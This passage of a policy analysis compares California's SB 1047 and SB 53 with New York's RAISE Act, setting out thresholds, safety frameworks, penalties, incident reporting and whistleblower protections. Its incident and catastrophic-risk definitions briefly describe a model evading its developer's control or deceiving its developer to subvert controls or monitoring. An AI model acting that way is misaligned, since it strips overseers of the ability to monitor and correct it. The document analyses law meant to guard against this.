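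A company could also have become a developer by fine-tuning someone else's covered model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the computing. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would only have risen with inflation.

The bill defined critical harm as any of four kinds of harm that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, caused or "materially enabled":

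- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
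- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 set no minimum number of victims for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that harm from a model that combined obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon would not have been excluded, because an ordinary person could not do the same.

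### Duties before training and before release

Before a company began a training run using $200 million of computing, for example, SB 1047 would have required it to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated, well-funded attackers. The company would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled.

The company would then have had to write a safety and security protocol, SB 1047's version of a safety framework. It had to set out how the company would test for the risk of critical harm, what might happen if someone removed the model's safeguards, and when the company would order a shutdown. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. The company also had to publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

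SB 1047 would have let a company choose the tests and safeguards in its protocol, but successfully carrying out that protocol had to amount to reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could therefore have followed its protocol exactly and still violated the bill if the protocol was too weak.

The bill required the company to assess, after training, whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The company also had to take reasonable care in implementing safeguards, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

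The same prohibition would have applied to the company's own use of the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. For example, the company could not have used a dangerous model in-house to write software. SB 1047 was clearer about internal models than the AI LEAD Act is.

Several duties continued after release:

- **Audits.** From January 1, 2026, the company had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report.
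- **Statements of compliance.** The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general, including the results of the risk assessment. The first was due within 30 days of the model's release or first use.
- **Incident reports.** The company had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a failure of the controls on it.

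The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off those customers' machines.

The bill did not require a company to get the state's permission before releasing a model, and the attorney general might not have seen the company's risk assessment until 30 days after the release. He would have needed a warning from another source, such as an incident report or an employee, to stop a dangerous release in time. The bill prohibited companies from retaliating against employees who took such concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner.

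### What the attorney general could ask a court to do

The attorney general could have sued over any violation, but only some violations by a developer carried a civil penalty. The violation had to cause death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the scale of a critical harm. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, measured at average cloud prices. For the company with the $200 million training run, the caps would have been as follows:

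| Violation | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| The company fails to publish its protocol, without causing harm or an imminent threat | None |
| A first violation causes one of the listed harms or poses an imminent threat to public safety | $20 million |
| A later violation does the same | $60 million |

The bill did not explain how to count violations. If poor security and a skipped test both contributed to one accident, a court would have had to decide whether they counted as a single violation or as a first violation and a later one, which together would have carried a maximum penalty of $80 million.

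Tying the penalty to training costs had an advantage over a fixed sum because the caps would have risen with a company's spending. A company that spent $1 billion on computing would have faced caps of $100 million and $300 million. The state could probably have collected the money, since a company able to buy $200 million of computing can usually pay $20 million. But that company's cap would have been $20 million whether the violation injured one person or killed a thousand, and $20 million is 4 percent of the $500 million in damage that could qualify as a critical harm.

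The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, without a cap. The version before the Assembly privacy committee in June had provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final text listed only "monetary damages" and did not specify who would receive them, so victims could not have been sure that a successful state suit would compensate them. To stop companies from making themselves judgment-proof, the bill required courts to disregard a corporate structure if the companies had set it up to avoid liability unreasonably and it would frustrate recovery.

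Injunctions were the attorney general's main tool before an accident. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, warned Newsom in August that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred. According to Calvin's overview, existing California law limited this power, because a court grants an injunction only if a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. A late audit report would seldom meet that test, but the planned release of a dangerous model's weights might well, since the developer could not recall downloaded copies.

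The attorney general would have been in a stronger position than under the AI LEAD Act, because releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would itself have violated SB 1047. But they would still have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable, without an accident as evidence.

### Reasonable care and ordinary lawsuits

The California Legislature listed four considerations to help courts decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None was conclusive. If the company with the $200 million run had skipped a test that all its competitors performed, the omission would have counted against it, but the comparison would have been of little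 use to the court if every developer had skipped the test.

SB 1047 gave injured people no right to sue but preserved their rights under other laws. For example, if an attacker used a model to shut down a hospital's power and a patient died, the patient's family could still have brought a negligence or product liability claim, although proximate cause would have remained an obstacle.

The bill might have helped such a family indirectly. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence when someone violates a statute and the violation causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The presumption would have added little to a claim that the developer had broken the general duty of reasonable care, because the family would already have had to prove carelessness. Breaches of specific duties, such as failing to get an audit,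 would have been easier to prove but harder to connect to the death. The published protocol and audit reports might have been more useful to the family, as evidence of what the company knew and had promised to do.

Wiener and his critics disagreed about how much of this liability was new. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that software developers face little liability under existing law, because their contracts with users often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. That argument is weak for catastrophes, because most victims would have no contract with the developer and would have suffered injury or physical damage. But the firm was right that the state's penalties and injunctions went beyond existing tort law.

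### Amendments that narrowed enforcement

The June version gave the state more power. Penalties were 10 and 30 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and did not depend on harm. The attorney general could ask a court to order a model deleted. A new Frontier Model Division would have issued safety standards and accredited auditors, and company officers would have certified compliance under penalty of perjury. By August 2, when Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener, the penalties were based only on computing costs.

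In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) proposed relying much more heavily on liability. It argued that AI safety was too new a field for the state to know which precautions worked, and that applying its own safety policy to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". Under its plan, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it and describe it honestly, but could have chosen its contents. Apart from enforcing those duties, the state would have intervened before an accident only if public safety faced an imminent catastrophic risk. If a weak protocol had contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would have shared liability even if someone else had misused the model.

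Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it, because they can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from planning one on its machine. This argument is also a reply to developers who would blame only the attacker, but it depends on the claim that training can reliably produce refusals.

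Wiener accepted part of the plan. Calvin's overview lists the main changes that followed on August 15:

- Civil penalties against developers now required harm or an imminent threat.
- A duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm became a duty of reasonable care.
- The new division disappeared, and the Government Operations Agency took over a smaller set of its tasks under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
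- The penalty of perjury disappeared, as did the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies.

The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) covered the changes the next day. Some changes since June made the bill stricter for developers. The final bill required third-party audits from 2026, two years earlier than the June version. The amendments also required companies to publish protocols and audit reports that had previously gone only to the state.

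Lawmakers kept the customer checks for computing clusters and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. Anthropic described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

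### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Many critics objected that developers could not know what the bill required. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that no standard measures of AI safety existed for companies or their auditors to apply. Calvin replied that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, and the Assembly committee noted that developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. These replies only partly answered the objection, because SB 1047's auditors would have had to judge reasonable care every year without an accident to study, which a court has in a negligence suit. Anthropic feared that this could draw audits away from the most important safety measures. The Government Operations Agency was supposed to issue guidance and binding rules for audits, but it had until January 2027, a year after audits would have become mandatory.

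Developers of open models feared being held responsible for copies they could not control. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the user who intended harm, not on a developer who could not foresee or block every misuse. In response to a related worry about shutdowns, the committee limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, so a downloaded model would not have contained a "kill switch". Calvin added that the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker.

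Fine-tuning remained a difficulty because the original developer would have stayed responsible for a model until another company used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, nearly a third of the minimum for training a covered model from scratch. The committee noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behavior after training on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). A leaked estimate put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. The original developer would have had to anticipate the effects of any fine-tuning below the threshold, and the committee doubted that this was possible.

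The final bill counted a copy fine-tuned below the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove its safeguards. To hold the original developer responsible for harm from that copy, the attorney general would have had to argue that the original model had materially enabled the harm. The developer would still have had to consider such changes when testing the model before release. A cautious developer of a very capable model might therefore have decided not to publish the weights. That would have hurt open research, but it would also have been a sensible precaution if the model could help someone make a weapon.

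Critics also attacked the use of computing power as a measure of danger. Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold arbitrary and predicted that it would soon cover many startups, since the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. The committee conceded that a smaller model might one day be dangerous and that models above the threshold might be harmless, so it wanted the state to be able to update the threshold. The $100 million minimum protected small companies from such updates, but it also exempted any dangerous model that cost less to train, and only the legislature could have changed that.

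Andreessen Horowitz also objected to the bill on constitutional grounds. It argued that the bill would burden interstate commerce out of proportion to any benefit for California and would apply to developers with no connection to the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide the question.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the argument that AI safety was a matter only for the federal government. He objected mainly that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

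He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large AI system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and mentioned the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was preparing.

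The concern about small models had a basis in the bill's fixed $100 million minimum. But that was a reason to cover more models, and it does not explain why leaving the largest ones without these duties would be safer. The complaint about basic functions is less persuasive. SB 1047 addressed critical harm, so a company using a large model to summarize emails would not have needed a separate protocol for that task. Regulating by use also fits catastrophic misuse poorly, since the attacker chooses the use after the developer has released the model. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, and complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far.

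Newsom did not criticize the duty of reasonable care, the penalties or enforcement by the attorney general, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors". On the day of the veto, he announced that experts would help the state develop new safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The group included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and its "trust but verify" approach shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

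## California's SB 53 and its disclosure duties

The experts Newsom called on after the veto published their report on June 17, 2025. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out many of the report's recommendations (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, the same day Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in Congress. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a way to build public trust without holding back innovation.

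### Why the experts and Wiener favored transparency

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but a state that waits for proof of danger may act too late. The report recommended policies that produce evidence, such as published safety practices and incident reports.

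Developers have most of this evidence but share little of it. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for transparency about measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for transparency about the effects of their models after release. The experts compared this with the tobacco and oil industries, where companies knew of dangers but played them down in public. They also argued that disclosure places little burden on developers, because they already collect most of the information for their own use. Publishing it could start a "race to the top", since customers and critics would notice which companies took fewer precautions.

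Bommasani and colleagues called independent risk assessment "essential" in addition to disclosure, because a developer can disclose only what it knows, and no developer fully understands its own models. Independent assessment was the "verify" in their motto, "trust but verify".

Wiener told the Assembly SB 53 would show that "safety does not stifle success". He presumably had a political reason too, since Newsom would find it harder to veto a bill based on the advice of his own experts.

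### Which developers the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, shows that the 10^26-operation threshold includes both the first training run and any fine-tuning or other later training that the developer applies to an earlier model. For example, a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve it has a frontier model. A company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold.

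A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates, such as a parent company, together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup with $200 million in revenue could therefore train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of powerful models, and quoted the expert report's warning against thresholds based on a company's size. Lawmakers had just raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, which left more developers with only the lighter duties.

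The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on the definitions until June 1, 2026, and must send the legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. The department cannot change the definitions itself.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, and each part of that definition excludes some harms. The thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage apply to each incident separately. If a model carried out a thousand unconnected frauds costing $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would meet the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

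The three kinds of incident on the statute's list have limits too:

- **Weapons.** The model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon must be expert-level. Help with conventional explosives does not count.
- **Unsupervised conduct.** A cyberattack or crime by the model does not count if a human meaningfully supervises it. The only crimes on the list are murder, assault, extortion and theft, which leaves out arson that damages only property.
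- **Loss of control.** A model that evades its developer or user need not commit a crime, but the risk must still be of harm above the thresholds.

These limits leave some cyberattacks uncovered. Suppose criminals use a model to write malicious code, approve each step themselves, and black out a city at a cost of $3 billion. The model did not help with a listed weapon, humans supervised it, and it followed its users' instructions. If the criminals had bypassed its safeguards, the state could argue that the model evaded its developer's control, but it would be more natural to say that the criminals evaded the safeguards. SB 1047 would have covered this attack if the model had given precise instructions for it.

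The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions as its own.

CalMatters (2025) reported that critics wanted the definition to include environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination. Those harms usually build up through many separate events, so a law about single disasters fits them poorly.

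### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute, on its website. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Four concern the assessment of models: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the review of both before release or extensive internal use, and the use of third parties to check them. Two concern dangers inside the company, which are the theft of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The other four are industry standards, incident response, internal governance and updates to the framework.

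The developer decides what to promise on each subject. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but need not meet any particular standard. A developer could set a high threshold for danger, or admit that it seldom uses outside evaluators, and still have a valid framework. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required the framework to describe testing "in specific detail". The final text omits those words, which matters because it is hard to prove that a developer broke a vague promise.

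Several developers had already published safety policies voluntarily, but under SB 53 a large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its safety framework, and can face a penalty for breaking it. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that without such a law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs to compete.

A developer can still lower its own standards. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

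### Reports at release and on internal use

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

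Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 does not require a public report for a model used only by the developer's staff, because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the confidential portal for submitting them.

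An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Keeping them confidential is partly justified, since details of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the office receives only summaries, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the full assessment or to stop the developer from using the model.

### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The definition has four parts:

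| Reportable event | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, resulting in death or bodily injury | A theft that has not yet injured anyone |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Near misses, and disasters outside the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control that damages only property or computer systems |
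| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception in a test designed to elicit it, deception of anyone other than the developer, and evasion without deception |

Only the deception provision applies before anyone is harmed. If a foreign spy copied the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was injured. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

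Lawmakers narrowed the list of reportable incidents in September 2025. The expert report offers some support for the change, since it recommended starting with a tight definition so that trivial reports would not obscure important ones. But catastrophes are rare, so near misses are one of the state's few ways to learn how one might happen.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. It must still send its report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The 24-hour rule does not cover the stolen weights, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

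A report gives the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Business groups complained that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53 mostly solves that problem by allowing amended reports.

Members of the public may also report incidents, though the office does not have to review their reports. Nobody can obtain a report through a public records request. The office may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. From 2027 it must also produce an anonymized annual summary, which CalMatters noted will not identify the models involved.

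The office may also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal rule instead, but would violate SB 53 if it broke that rule.

### False statements and civil penalties

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they are following their frameworks.

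The ban has an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable given what was happening at the time. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but the tests behind that claim turn out to be flawed. The exception protects the developer if nobody could reasonably have noticed the flaw. If the safety team had circulated a warning that the tests were unreliable and the executive who made the announcement had not read it, she might have acted in good faith, but her statement would probably not have been reasonable.

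The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity, but only from large developers. SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they also break the law if they lie about their models or conceal a deadly incident.

The September amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups still thought this excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They did not get the 60 days, but a court could set a small penalty for a minor error because the amount depends on severity. For catastrophic risk, the more serious problem is that penalties could be too low, because SB 53 does not explain how to count violations and a court might treat a long period of neglect as a single one.

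SB 53 also does not expressly authorize the attorney general to seek an injunction, which would have been his main tool under SB 1047 for acting before an accident. He would have to rely on other law to stop a dangerous release.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

Because SB 53 requires no inspections, the state may depend on employees to report what a developer has left out of its documents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to prevent such reports. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if she had reasonable cause to believe that the information showed such a danger or violation.

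SB 53 protects an employee only if she reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect her if she goes to a journalist.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer on the billing system who sees an alarming message does not. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of law but not those who report dangers that break no law. The September amendments removed SB 53's protection for contractors, although outside testers may be among the first to find a dangerous ability.

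Unlike the rest of SB 53, these provisions cover any foundation model at a frontier developer, including one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore report a dangerous small model that the company's safety framework did not have to address.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except those accused in them.

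If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Suppose a company fires a tester a month after she writes to the attorney general. She must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that her letter contributed to the decision. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

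She can also ask for a temporary order, for instance to keep her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from speaking up.

### A developer that skips a promised test

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue publishes a framework promising that, before each release, an outside laboratory will test whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Because a competitor is about to launch a product, the company releases its model without the test, and nobody is hurt.

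A company that skips a test required by its own framework violates SB 53 and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The attorney general would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the test would have found anything. Under SB 1047, skipping the test would have carried no civil penalty unless it caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could have asked for an injunction.

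The company must also publish a transparency report. If the report discloses that no outside evaluator took part, anyone who compares it with the framework can discover the violation. If the report claims that the laboratory tested the model, the false statement is a second violation, and the maximum penalty rises to $2 million.

A false report would be harder to detect. A covered employee could report it to the attorney general and be protected from retaliation. The laboratory's staff would know that they had never tested the model, but SB 53 would not protect them if they reported it. The Office of Emergency Services would probably not find out, because skipping a test is not a critical safety incident and SB 53 makes no official responsible for checking releases against frameworks.

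If the framework promised only that the company's own staff would question the model about viruses, and they did, the company would not violate SB 53 by releasing the model without an outside test, even if every competitor used one. The attorney general would need a different ground, such as a framework that omitted one of the ten required subjects or a misleading claim about how thorough the testing was. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the company's protocol was too weak to amount to reasonable care.

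A company could also try to escape a promise in its published framework by deleting it the day before a release. Since the company has 30 days to publish a change, it might argue that the new framework took effect at once and that the public could learn of it later. The attorney general could answer that a company must comply with the framework it has published, so the old promise remained binding until the new version appeared. The text does not settle the question, but the attorney general's reading fits the purpose of SB 53 better, because the public cannot rely on a published promise that a company can secretly withdraw.

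### What SB 53 dropped from SB 1047

The second version of the example shows the most important difference between the two measures. SB 1047 would have set a minimum level of care, while SB 53 holds a developer to the level it has chosen. The legislature's findings mention that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but no section of SB 53 requires them to do so.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
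|---|---|---|
| Care | Reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No general duty of care |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut down models under its control | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, plus a 24-hour notice to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger |
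| Civil penalty for developers | Up to 10 or 30 percent of computing costs, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation by a large developer, with or without harm |

Wiener had tried to keep the audits, and the version of SB 53 that went through committee in the summer of 2025 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own protocols. In an earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this as a way to follow the experts' advice on third-party assessment, and said the late start would give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

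Lawmakers removed the audits in September, along with the higher penalties and the protection for contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the changes to opponents' concerns, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that they followed lobbying by the technology industry. Dropping the audits was the change that departed furthest from the expert report, because it removed the main independent check on what developers say about themselves.

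A year later, in September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405 and chaired the committee that had approved the 2030 audits. She said the state cannot expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

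## New York's RAISE Act, from a release ban to a reporting law

New York also moved from a standard of care to disclosure, but it did so within a single Act. In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores that would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of it early the next year through a follow-up law, which New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, Hochul wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

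Governor Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, in mid-March. On a literal reading, the release ban was in force for about a week before the amendment repealed it.

### The release ban of June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Before deploying a frontier model, a company had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation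 or legal compliance, so the ban extended to models that never reached a customer.

Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

The bill also dealt expressly with harm that someone else inflicts with a developer's model. If a terrorist used a model's advice to release a pathogen, the deaths would have counted against the developer only if all of the following were true:

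- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the deaths;
- the terrorist's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

These conditions resemble proximate cause and the reasonable alternative design test in product liability law. The word "probable" would have caused the most trouble for the state. A developer could have argued that no particular user was likely to be a terrorist, and the attorney general could have replied that among millions of users, at least one probably would be. The bill did not specify whether to measure probability for each user or across all of them.

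Critics said the ban was too vague. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. That overstates the power of the attorney general, who would have had to convince a judge. But the bill set no figure for an acceptable risk, and a developer deciding whether to release a model would have had no earlier cases to consult.

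*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the 2025 bill, called it "centrally a transparency bill". That fairly describes most of its provisions, which concerned documents and incident reports. The release ban was different because the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce it with an injunction, as well as a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

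### What the amendment changed

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the original article. Most of the new text follows SB 53.

| Subject | Version passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
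| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Covered only if training used more than 10^26 operations |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the company must follow its own safety framework |
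| Use inside the company | Counts as deployment | Company sends the state summaries of its risk assessments |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, and events such as stolen weights or failed controls that show an increased risk of it | The same four events as in SB 53 |
| State access to the safety plan | Almost complete copy on request | No right to the full copy |
| False statements | Illegal if the company knows they are false or misleading | Illegal unless made in good faith and reasonable |
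| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | None in the Act |

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the company releases it with weak safeguards. Under the 2025 version, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. Under the final version, the release is lawful if the company's safety framework permits it and its public statements are accurate. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality in business, but that requires a violation.

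The final version also drops the clause about harm inflicted by another person. The clause is less necessary now because none of the penalties depends on whether the company caused harm. A company may still argue that someone else was responsible for a disaster, but that would not be a defense against a charge of failing to report it.

Some changes from the 2025 version made the bill stricter for developers. The final version covers smaller disasters, makes false statements easier to prove, and adds public reports on each new model. It also creates a state office to oversee developers.

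### Duties from January 2027

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's framework requirements as identical. Both cover the same ten subjects, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general could therefore challenge a vague framework more easily. Companies will probably publish one document for both states, in which case Californians will also benefit from the stricter wording.

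The Act requires all frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of either determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The better reading is that the earlier date counts, though a developer might claim that it can wait for the later one, after a long internal investigation. A developer would normally reach a reasonable belief before a firm conclusion, so the reasonable-belief test would have no effect if the later date counted.

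The short reporting deadline is less valuable than it looks because the act defines an incident as narrowly as California's law does and leaves out a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. The filing resembles a license, but the Act gives the state no power to refuse or revoke it, so a company that files a complete statement and pays its fees may operate.

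As in California, the attorney general can seek a penalty only from large developers, and on the same grounds. The Act rules out a private right of action but leaves people's rights under other laws intact.

### No audits or whistleblower section

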